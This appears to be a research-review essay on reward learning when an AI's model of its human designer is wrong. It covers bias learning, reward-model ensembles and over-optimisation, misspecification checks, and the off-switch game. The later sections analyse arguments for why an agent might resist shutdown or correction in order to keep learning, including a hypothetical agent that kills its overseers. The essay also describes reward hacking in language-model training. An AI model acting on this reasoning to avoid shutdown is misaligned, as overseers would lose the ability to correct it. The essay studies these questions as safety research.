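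Seeing how someone reached a decision might help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a confident bet from Bob in poker, holding a strong hand that he can beat only with two particular tens. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. She makes the same call either way, but relies on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. A designer's notes and test runs might similarly reveal more than her finished reward function, though an agent would need assumptions to interpret those too.

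People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an agent needs some too.

### Learning a bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an agent can learn a person's biases with a few such assumptions. In both of their methods, the agent assumes that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. In one method it also knows what she wants in some tasks, and in the other it also assumes that she is close to optimal.

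The researchers simulated 12 people moving through 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One person planned optimally. Five others each had one bias: short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence about where their moves would lead, or one of two forms of hyperbolic discounting. The remaining six were noisy versions of the first six. A neural network learned to imitate how each person planned, and the agent then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce that person's behaviour. One method trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. The other started with a network trained on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

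The table averages the published results over the six people without noise and the six with it. A score of 100% means the inferred reward led to the best possible behaviour.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
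| Network that starts near optimality, then learns | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |

As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, the network with no starting assumption inferred almost useless rewards but was the best at predicting what people would do on new maps. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the network that started near optimality. The rewards inferred by the network with no starting assumption presumably contained information about the person's goals, but in a form that made sense only when combined with the strange planner it had learned.

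Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the inaccuracy of a neural-network planner outweighs the benefit. This is true for the people without noise, for whom an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption scored 96%. For the noisy people, the learned planners did far better than that exact planner. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have closed much of this gap, but the comparison doesn't include one.

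To apply the method with known rewards to reward design, researchers would give people an objective, record the proxies they write for it, and learn their habits from how the proxies differ from the objective. The thousands of examples needed are far more than one designer could supply, so researchers would have to pool many designers and hope that a new one had similar habits. People might also write proxies more carefully for an assigned objective than for their own.

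Learning the right bias could be worth this effort, because a biased person sometimes reveals more than a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away no matter what the rewards are worth, so her choice reveals nothing about which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an agent that knows about her optimism learns her preference.

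### Averaging and stacking

An agent that can't learn one good designer model could keep several. The standard Bayesian method assigns a probability to each combination of designer model and reward, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the probability concentrates on the combination closest to the truth in KL divergence.

Suppose again that the designer wants reward B but writes proxy A 70% of the time. The agent has two designer models. One treats her as careful, with β = 10. The other allows for her habit of writing proxy A but underestimates how strong it is.

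| Designer model and reward | How often it predicts proxy A | Divergence from her real behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, wants A | 88% | 0.12 |
| Careful, wants B | 12% | 0.92 |
| Has a habit, wants A | 97% | 0.46 |
| Has a habit, wants B | 40% | 0.18 |

The best explanation has the right reward and the right kind of bias, but after 100 proxies in the usual proportion, the agent favours a careful designer who wants reward A by about 870 to 1. If the habit model had predicted proxy A 60% of the time instead of 40%, the agent would have favoured the best explanation by about 13,000 to 1. Adding a designer model with the right kind of bias therefore helps only if the model also gets the size of the bias roughly right.

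Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend combining models by stacking. This method leaves out each observation in turn, uses every model to predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that make the combined predictions most accurate. In their example, the data come from a normal distribution centred on 3.4, and the candidate models are centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. After 100 typical observations, Bayesian averaging favours 3 over 4 by about 22,000 to 1. Stacking gives roughly 60% of the weight to 3 and 40% to 4, which predicts better.

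Stacking also handles near-duplicates better. If an analyst adds more copies of the candidate centred on 4, Bayesian averaging gives that value more weight, but stacking's predictions stay the same. This would help an agent whose engineers had written ten slight variations on one designer model and only one alternative.

But for the designer with the 70% habit, many sets of weights predict her proxies equally well. One is the earlier blend of 76% reward A and 24% reward B, which assumes a careful designer. Another gives 53% to a designer who has a habit and wants A, and 47% to one who has a habit and wants B. Both predict proxy A 70% of the time. Stacking keeps reward B under consideration, but its weights measure how much each explanation helps with prediction, so they don't give the probability that the designer wants B.

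Stacking also needs plenty of data. Yao and colleagues found the leave-one-out estimates poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter, and an agent with a single proxy has no data left to predict from once that proxy is held out. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) justifies stacking in Bayesian terms when the true model is missing from the list but the analyst can still specify beliefs about it. That justification fails when the true model can't be specified at all, which seems closer to the position of an agent with a human designer.

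### Acting on the most pessimistic model

The agent could instead choose the action whose worst expected value across its designer models is highest, without weighting them. In the earlier example of a proxy that ignores lava, crossing saves time worth 1 and the possible penalty is 10. Crossing seems worth nearly +1 if the agent assumes that the designer tested on lava, but if it assumes that her map had none, the odds of a penalty stay even and crossing is worth −4. A pessimistic agent judges crossing by the −4 and goes around.

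An agent that combined the two models by Bayes' rule, starting with a 10% probability on the map without lava, would cross the lava. The proxy is somewhat more likely under that model, so the model's probability would rise to about 13%, and half of that would go to the lava being harmful. The odds that the lava is harmless would then be about 14 to 1, and crossing is worthwhile when they are above 9 to 1.

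Under this rule, one absurd model can rule out every useful action. If the list includes a designer who always writes the opposite of what she wants, every action that looks good under the ordinary model looks equally bad under the reversed one, so the agent does best by doing nothing. Someone has to exclude the reversed model, and since the proxies give no grounds for doing so, pessimism needs normative assumptions just as learning does.

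A related rule is to act only when the action is better than some default, such as asking, under every designer model. Jewson describes a similar practice in statistics, in which analysts repeat their work under other plausible models and review the likelihood if the conclusions change much. If the default has the same value under every model, requiring agreement allows the same actions that a pessimist would prefer to the default. Neither rule helps when all the models share the same error.

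### Ensembles of reward models

Language-model developers have tested some of these rules on a large scale. Training against a reward model can lead to over-optimisation, in which the reward scores keep rising while the answers get worse. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models instead of one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they knew the true score of every answer. They trained five smaller reward models on its judgements, with the same data but different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores:

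- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, proportional to the variance of the scores

They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per question, using the lowest score and penalising disagreement each prevented over-optimisation. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the researchers had mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. With those mislabelled comparisons, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

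Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers. These are good results, but the labelling errors were random, much like the mistakes in the Boltzmann model, and real raters also have systematic biases.

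In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on each of the two tasks (of three) that used human preference data, two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

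More diverse ensembles did better. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model scored the answers chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining higher than the original model's answers 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors that training exploited. Lists made up about 8% of the helpful-assistant answers in the preference data, but about 50% of the model's answers after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Every ensemble member gave these answers high scores, so taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement could not expose the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers are far from their training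 data.

### Why more members don't solve the problem

A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each of m judges scores the better of two answers higher by 1 on average, with errors of variance s² and a correlation of ρ between any two judges. The probability that the ensemble picks the better answer is

Φ( √( m / (s² × (1 + ρ(m − 1))) ) )

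where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If s = 1, one judge is right 84% of the time. Five independent judges are right 98.7% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 the figure is only 90%, and no number of extra judges can raise it above 92%.

Models from different companies may not be very independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, cites a study by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as independence would predict. It also cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

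Low correlations between pairs of judges can also be misleading, according to work by Chen cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, and any two are wrong together 1% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. All three might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong together 1% of the time, which is ten times the rate for fully independent judges. The higher rate matters because training pushes a language model toward the cases that all three judges get wrong.

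*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of four different language models that judged answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. This is evidence against relying on variety alone. It is a weak test of pessimism, because the researchers averaged the scores and one of the judges was the model they were training.

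*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward from an ensemble of reward models and treats the members as independent estimates of the true reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the ensemble with one model that outputs a distribution over rewards. Both could help with errors from limited data, but a bias common to all the raters would still affect every estimate. Reducing the compute an ensemble needs can also make its members more alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added modules. The added modules worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers did, perhaps because they let the members differ more.

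### Is this an ensemble of designer models?

These reward models mostly share one designer model. In both 2023 studies, the ensemble members trained on human or simulated preferences learned from the same comparisons and used the same assumption about how preferences lead to choices. They differ in the reward they inferred, so they are more like the candidate rewards that the Lavaland planner sampled from a single posterior. Their failures therefore don't show that an ensemble of designer models would fail.

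An ensemble of designer models would interpret the same comparisons differently. One member could assume that raters choose longer answers because those answers are better, and another that raters are biased towards length. In the earlier example of an answer with 4,000 extra words, the first member would add a bonus of 2 and the second nothing. An agent that used the lower score would gain nothing from padding its answers.

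This might have limited the long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, since the summaries raters preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected. It probably wouldn't have prevented the lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The raters showed no bias towards lists for a designer model to correct, so the error must have arisen in how the reward models generalised. An agent would need a variety of designer models and learned rewards to guard against both failures, and someone would still have to think of the length bias before adding a designer model that allowed for it.

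## Can an agent notice that its designer model is wrong, and what should it do then?

An agent with several designer models can still go wrong if all the models share an error. Bayes' rule won't reveal the error, because it only compares the models with one another. The agent needs to check separately whether even the best model explains the evidence well.

A low probability isn't enough to show that something is wrong. If a designer could have written a million different proxies, any one of them may be very improbable even when the agent's model of her is exactly right. The agent has to know how improbable the evidence would normally be under its model, and it can find out by simulation. Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check. For an agent that infers rewards, it could work like this:

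1. Draw a candidate reward from the posterior.
2. Use the designer model to simulate the proxies or orders that a person who wanted this reward would give.
3. Reduce the simulated data to one number, such as how often she orders a particular action.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of simulations in which the number is at least as extreme as in the real data. A very small share suggests that the model is wrong.

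The climate controller that wouldn't leave the room alone could have used such a check. Under its model, a person orders it to change nothing at most a third of the time. If she gives that order nine times out of ten, the chance of so many under the model is at most 1 in 2,800. But if the controller had instead compared the number of orders to raise the temperature and humidity with the number to lower them, it would have found an ordinary difference of one and missed the fault. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which studies faulty statistical programs that language models write, proves that with enough simulations the check catches a fault that makes the chosen number extreme. Someone therefore has to guess in advance which number a fault would affect that way.

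The check can also come too late. Take the designer who wants reward B but writes proxy A 70% of the time. After ten proxies, seven of them proxy A, an agent that assumes β = 10 favours reward A by about 3,000 to 1. It expects her to write proxy A 88% of the time, so it would see seven or fewer in ten with probability 11%, and the check detects no problem. After a hundred proxies, 70 of them proxy A, the corresponding probability is about one in a million, and the check detects the misfit. By then the agent has long been sure of the wrong reward. It may also respond badly to the misfit. If it lowers β to about 4.2, its model with reward A matches her habit exactly and the misfit disappears, but the agent is still practically certain that she wants A.

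An agent that sees only one proxy reward may be unable to tell that its designer model is wrong. When the proxy is itself one of the candidate rewards, as is usual if both are linear in the same features, that candidate always fits, because a designer who wanted exactly what she wrote could not have written anything better. Proxies for several maps give the agent more to check, since there may be no single reward that explains them all.

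### Ten orders of obedience

Milli and colleagues devised a simpler test for a robot that learns from orders by maximum likelihood. Such a robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights makes the ordered action best, so if it would reject many first orders, it is probably missing a feature. Since a person gives only one first order, the test treats each early order as if it were the first:

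1. The robot obeys every order during a burn-in period, which lasted ten rounds in the experiment.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and works out whether it would have obeyed.
3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts to act on what it has inferred from the full history. Otherwise it remains obedient.

In simulations, this test increased the reward earned by robots with missing features and made no difference for robots with none missing. It would also help the climate controller, provided that a tie between actions counts as a refusal. If the controller were ordered to change nothing nine times out of ten, it would score 10% and keep obeying.

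But ten orders are a small sample. If the engineer requires a score of at least nine out of ten, a robot that can explain only 80% of orders still passes 38% of the time.

The test has another weakness that more orders wouldn't fix. A robot that measures nine features can find weights that explain any single order among ten randomly drawn actions, so it gets a perfect score even if the person cares about twenty features and the robot is missing eleven. Adding features to the robot's model makes the test less able to detect the ones still missing.

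The test also requires the robot to use maximum likelihood, because a robot with a prior might disobey its first order even if it had all the right features. Milli and colleagues see this as another reason to use maximum likelihood, although it is the cruder estimate.

### Judging each push by the effort it wasted

Bobu and colleagues' robot tests each input as it arrives by inferring β along with the reward, instead of fixing β in advance. A high β fits best when some candidate reward explains what the person did, and a low β fits best when none does, because her behaviour then looks random under every candidate. At β = 0, all candidates predict her behaviour equally well, so the robot learns nothing from it. The candidates must all have weights of the same overall size, since doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

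To interpret demonstrations, the robot compared 19 candidate rewards at nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. When 12 people guided the arm around a laptop, which it had a feature for, the robot paired the correct reward with a high β in 10 of the demonstrations. When they protected their own bodies, which it had no feature for, it usually inferred a low β.

Low reliability can also be a false alarm. In another task, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best demonstration under that measure was to push the cup down at once and then slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural. The robot had the right feature but couldn't clearly identify the reward from just one of these demonstrations, though it could from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish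 a missing reward from a wrong model of how people act.

Physical corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from wasted effort:

estimated β = k / [2λ × (effort of the push − least effort with the same effect)]

Here effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ sets how much she is assumed to mind the effort. The effect is the change in the features the robot knows about.

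Suppose a person pushes the arm three units away from her and one unit down, and the robot measures only height. Her effort is 10, but pushing one unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with an effort of 1. If she was trying to lower the arm, she wasted 9 units of effort. A push of one unit down and 0.3 sideways wastes only 0.09, so its estimated β is 100 times higher.

The robot then converts the estimate into a probability that it can explain the push, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It scales how much it learns from the push by that probability, so if the probability is zero, its learned reward doesn't change.

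In recordings from 12 people, the estimated β was significantly higher when a person was correcting a feature the robot knew (p = 0.0017), and close to zero otherwise. When a feature was missing in the live study, the method reduced regret and made the robot's weights shift significantly less (p = 0.0025), but there was no significant difference when the feature was present (p = 0.1584). This is good evidence that the method works for simple tasks with a few features, but it needs recorded pushes for calibration, a step the researchers couldn't yet automate. They expect the principle to extend to other kinds of input, though they tested only demonstrations and corrections.

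### Faults that pass the tests

Carey objects that a system which handles only some kinds of misspecification remains incorrigible under the others. In a repeated version of his game, the burn-in test would catch the sign error. A person who would be harmed by the risky action keeps ordering the safe one, but the faulty robot values the risky action more highly under every candidate. Left to its own choices, it would have followed none of her orders, so the test keeps it obedient. But the robot that mistakes two actions for one passes the test, because it seems to predict her perfectly. Carey accepts that the test prevents some bad plans. His objection is strongest when engineers rely on the test instead of a hard-coded shutdown, since a pass may make them trust a robot whose fault the test can't detect.

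An agent cannot detect some faults in its designer model from the training environment. If the designer's map has no lava, no proxy reward she writes for that map can conflict with a wrong belief about lava. The agent that wrongly thought she had tested on lava gave her proxy a 73% probability if lava was harmless, so it had no reason to find the proxy surprising.

Comparisons between language-model answers can reveal only some of the faults in a model of the raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Given the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 69% prefer A to C. Only 40% do, so enough data will expose the error. But suppose half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if all the raters chose at random, and the model fits perfectly with equal rewards.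 If each rater compares only one pair, the data can't show that there are two groups. Rankings of all three answers would, because B would always come in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result by Qin and colleagues that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers rather than pairwise comparisons.

A good fit in training also doesn't guarantee good behaviour once a system optimises the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats an inferred reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that the training data happened to reward. It gives an example in which the reward seems predictive in training, but optimising it makes acceptable answers less common. To find such faults, engineers need evidence from situations where the spurious feature doesn't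 coincide with what people find acceptable.

### What to do after an alarm

Once an agent suspects that its designer model is wrong, it shouldn't choose a fallback by maximising expected reward under the posterior derived from that model. Engineers have to choose at least the first response in advance, and each of the main options can do harm.

| Fallback | Protects against | Does harm when |
|---|---|---|
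| Optimise the proxy literally | Inferences the designer never intended | The proxy omits a hazard she didn't test |
| Obey the latest instruction | A confident but wrong posterior | She is mistaken, absent or too slow |
| Keep to behaviour seen in training | Unfamiliar hazards | Familiar behaviour has become dangerous, or the task needs something new |
| Stop | Harm from further action | Stopping is itself dangerous, or false alarms are frequent |
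| Ask | Errors the designer can correct | Nobody can answer in time, or the agent misreads the answer |

Optimising the stated reward literally is reasonable on the map the designer tested, because she has seen the result there. On a map with lava, it brings back the failure that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed IRD to prevent. It is still the most tempting default, because it seems to return control to the designer.

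Obedience is better when a person is paying attention, though the agent loses any benefit it could have gained by correcting her mistakes. Bobu and colleagues suggest one use of their method that conflicts with obedience, in which a robot ignores a correction it can't explain and continues its task. This may be sensible when someone bumps the arm, but Carey's faulty robot can't explain a shutdown request either, and it is dangerous because it continues. An agent can obey an instruction it doesn't understand without learning from it.

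Keeping to familiar behaviour can work even when the true reward is missing from the hypothesis space. The robot that measures only brightness has no candidate reward that penalises lava, so worst-case planning sends it into the lava. A rule against entering terrain of unfamiliar brightness would keep it out, because the training map contained only brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8, and lava has a value of 0.5. The rule would fail if lava were as dark as soil, or if a child were standing on a familiar path. The rule would also keep the robot away from harmless new terrain, much as a wide prior does.

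Stopping works better for a robot arm above an empty table than for a car in fast traffic. A sensitive test will also make the agent stop often when nothing is wrong. For example, an agent that checks 100 inputs a day and raises an alarm at the 5% level will stop about five times a day even if its model is correct.

A sensible combination would be for the agent to carry out explicit orders, keep to familiar behaviour while it waits for an answer, and stop if stopping is safe but no familiar action is. But this still relies on the engineer's judgement of what counts as familiar or safe.

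### Asking useful questions

Some recent work aims to make asking less burdensome. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own β, because a person can demonstrate one aspect of a task carefully while neglecting another. If her distance from a laptop varies widely, she may not care about it or may have been too busy keeping a cup upright, so the robot asks for more demonstrations.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Asking Smarter Questions* that this returns the work to someone who has already struggled with it. Their robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which she prefers. Before asking, it keeps what it learned about the features she taught well, discards its conclusions about the ones she neglected, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. It then picks the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from and tells her which features to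 focus on.

Correcting the robot's beliefs in this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% in simulations with few questions. The standard method starts with uncorrected beliefs from the flawed demonstrations, so it spends its early questions undoing those errors. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

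The agent still needs a model of the person to interpret her answers. When the robot tells her to focus on her distance from the cup, it assumes that nothing else affects her choice. If she picks a path because it keeps the cup upright, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about distance. The simulated people followed the instruction exactly, so the user study is better evidence of how well this assumption holds. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) suggests a less ambiguous correction, in which an object's position changes while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the correction.

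Neither questioning method can ask about a feature that is missing from the robot's list.

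## Does an uncertain agent stop deferring once it has learned all it can?

Each answer an agent gets from its designer makes it less uncertain about what she wants. In the off-switch game, that uncertainty is its reason for letting her switch it off, so an agent that asks good questions may gradually lose its reason to defer.

A calculation with the model from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a normal curve centred on 1, and switching off is worth 0. The table shows how much the robot expects to gain by waiting for the person's decision instead of acting at once.

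| Standard deviation of the robot's beliefs | Person always decides correctly | Person decides wrongly 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.010 |

Once the robot has little uncertainty left about what a person wants, even a 1% chance of human error outweighs anything it could learn by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if a person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what that person wants.

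Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this into a general objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. He argues that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it is intelligent enough to foresee this, it may not defer even before then.

### The sixth option

In Yudkowsky's example, an agent assigns a probability of one third to each of three candidate utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, which play the same role as candidate rewards. No outcome does well under all three. The agent also believes that people tend to act in ways that score fairly well under the correct function.

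The agent starts to optimise mostly for U1, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 is wrong and gives U2 and U3 a probability of 50% each. Yudkowsky first allows it five options, then adds a sixth. In the invented scores below, 1 is the best the agent could achieve if it knew the right function, and −0.4 is the score for pursuing a wrong one.

| Option | Score if U2 is right | Score if U3 is right | Expected score |
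|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with U1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Switch to U2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Switch to U3 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Compromise between U2 and U3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shut down and leave people to act | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With only the first five options, the agent prefers shutdown if

0.5 × U2(c) + 0.5 × U3(c) < 0.5 × U2(v₂) + 0.5 × U3(v₃)

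where c is the outcome of the compromise, v₂ is what people would bring about if U2 were right, and v₃ is what they would bring about if U3 were right. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side 0.6. The agent can consider people much less capable than itself and still prefer shutdown, because they would be pursuing the right thing.

This condition can fail. If U2 counts paperclips and U3 counts staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score higher than anything people would do. A wider range of candidates gives the agent more reason to defer. If a thousand candidates each valued a different object and the agent divided its resources equally, the compromise would score only 0.001, which people could easily beat.

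The sixth option removes this advantage. The agent avoids shutdown, finds out which function is right and loses only 0.05 to the delay. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective, but they note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference therefore depends on where else the agent can get information, as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

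Neth gives a more general reason why learning can compete with deferring. A theorem by I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected payoff, provided that the agent can still choose what to do afterwards. An agent that defers gives up that choice. By its own estimate, listening and then choosing is at least as good as listening and then obeying, because it could still choose to obey. When Rob thinks there is a 2% chance that Alice's answer about the hotel is misleading, it expects 40 from listening and then choosing, but slightly less than 40 from deferring.

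The theorem applies only to agents that maximise expected utility. Neth notes that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid information. But in this example, even a worst-case planner would take the sixth option, because that option's lowest score is 0.95.

### Why the agent may resist before it has learned anything

The agent doesn't know whether it will settle on U2 or U3, but it expects 0.95 either way, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Yudkowsky argues that if people can predict that an agent will eventually want to act without interference, a sufficiently intelligent agent can predict this too. He concludes that it will resist correction just as much as an agent that had the final utility function from the start.

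This conclusion applies to shutdown but not to everything the agent does. An agent that had U2 from the start would pursue it immediately. The uncertain agent accepts the delay because it will ask questions first and avoid steps it can't reverse. The argument also assumes the agent has time to learn. If it could reach only a 70% chance of identifying the right function before its task ended, acting on its best guess after the delay would score 0.53, and it would prefer to shut down.

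Some uncertainty may remain however long the agent studies people. Yudkowsky argues that if no evidence can resolve it, an agent that maximises expected utility will behave as if it had a single fixed utility function:

U_fixed = Σ P(i) × Uᵢ

where P(i) is the probability it still gives candidate i. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that its designer prefers dirt to grass by 1, and 40% sure that she prefers grass by 1. If it can never learn more, it will act as if it were certain that she prefers dirt by 0.2.

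Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and helped develop the off-switch game, accepts this mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says an agent can average over uncertainty it can't resolve, but that averaging is invalid while more evidence about the objective may arrive. A worst-case planner like the Lavaland robot doesn't average, so it would keep avoiding lava even if it knew it could never find out what lava was worth.

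Designers might try to preserve deference by making the agent believe that it can't learn the right function from watching people. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to defer. The agent preferred shutdown to a compromise because it expected people to do one thing if U2 was right and another if U3 was right, which means that their behaviour would reveal the right function. If people would do the same thing in both cases, and that action scored well under both functions, the agent could probably find another action that scored even better.

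Designers want the agent to treat an attempted shutdown as a sign that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has taken the attempt into account. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates on what it sees and trusts the result. Yudkowsky compares the belief designers want the agent to have to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Similarly, the agent would have to expect every conclusion it reached to be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Yudkowsky proposes this as a research direction and doesn't claim to have a working design.

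### When losing deference does no harm

If the agent learns the right utility function, people may have no reason to regret its resisting shutdown. In the example, they would get 0.6 by shutting it down and 0.95 by leaving it on. Yudkowsky agrees that if designers had a prior that reliably led to the right function, they could let the agent improve itself at any speed.

A defender of reward uncertainty can argue further that full updating isn't a separate problem. Suppose the true utility function is among the candidates, and the agent resists shutdown because it expects shutdown to make things worse. If it is right, people are better off with it running, and more capable agents should be wrong less often. On this view, the real dangers are a prior that excludes the truth and commercial pressure to build agents that act effectively instead of agents that form accurate beliefs.

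Rohin Shah (2019), then at CHAI, similarly argued in the *Alignment Newsletter* that by the time a well-specified agent has nothing left to learn, it should know that people don't want to die. He also doubted that an agent disabling its off switch is always catastrophic, since the agent might then do nothing until it had worked out why the person wanted to switch it off. In his view, really bad outcomes require the agent to become confident in the wrong reward.

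Even an agent that knows the right reward can have a reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. If she shouts "stop" because she has seen a child behind the robot, her order gives the robot information it lacked, and it should stop however well it knows her preferences.

### When the agent learns the wrong thing

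More capable agents may not correct a misspecified designer model, because the model determines what they count as a mistake. Including the true reward among the candidates is not enough either. For example, a designer may want reward B but habitually write proxy A. If an agent with both rewards among its candidates resists shutdown to study more of her proxies, it will only become more certain of reward A. Shah notes that the objection could apply in this way to an agent with a sound prior but a wrong model of its observations.

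The six options show how differently the agent and an engineer can judge the same plan. Let p be the probability that learning leads the agent to the right function. If it leads to the wrong one, the agent scores −0.4 and still loses 0.05 to the delay. The expected score from learning first is therefore

0.95p − 0.45(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.45

Letting the agent continue has a higher expected value than the 0.6 from shutdown only if p, the probability that the designer model will not mislead the agent, is above 75%. An agent that fully trusts its designer model will set p close to 1. An engineer who thinks the model has a one in three chance of misleading the agent sets p at about 67%. She expects only 0.48 from letting the agent continue, so she wants the shutdown button to work.

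The designer may not be able to correct the model later. Yudkowsky argues that the agent would resist a change to its prior for the same reason it resists shutdown, because the new prior would lead it to pursue something else. If she remembered lava only after the agent was running, she might be unable to add it to the hypothesis space. He allows that a small error needn't cause a conflict, because the agent's best plan may happen to be the one people want, or the agent may expect to lose more by fighting them than by accepting the change.

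### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell

Scott Alexander reconstructed the argument and published replies from both men in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In his version, an agent thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and they try to shut it down. They argue that if it lets them, they will fill the universe with good things that are at least the right colour. The agent asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills them and makes red paperclips. It wanted information that only they had, but it could get this without obeying them.

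Russell objects that the agent could be that sure of something so bad only if its prior gave every alternative zero probability. Yudkowsky answers that an agent can stop learning while still uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of collecting it. He believes that any learning rule people now know how to state would leave the agent at that point with an average utility function far from what people value.

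They also disagree about small errors. Alexander says that the argument still applies if the agent's utility function differs from the true one by 0.1%. Russell replies that if maximising a slightly wrong function still gives people 99.9% of the value they could have had, that is probably far better than they could manage unaided. His comparison is sound when the error is measured by how much value people lose. But a function could also be 99.9% right in the sense that it assigns the correct value to 999 out of 1,000 kinds of terrain, and still lead to disaster because it wrongly assigns the highest value to lava. Russell therefore needs a way of learning that limits the loss, which is harder to guarantee than a function that is right about most things.

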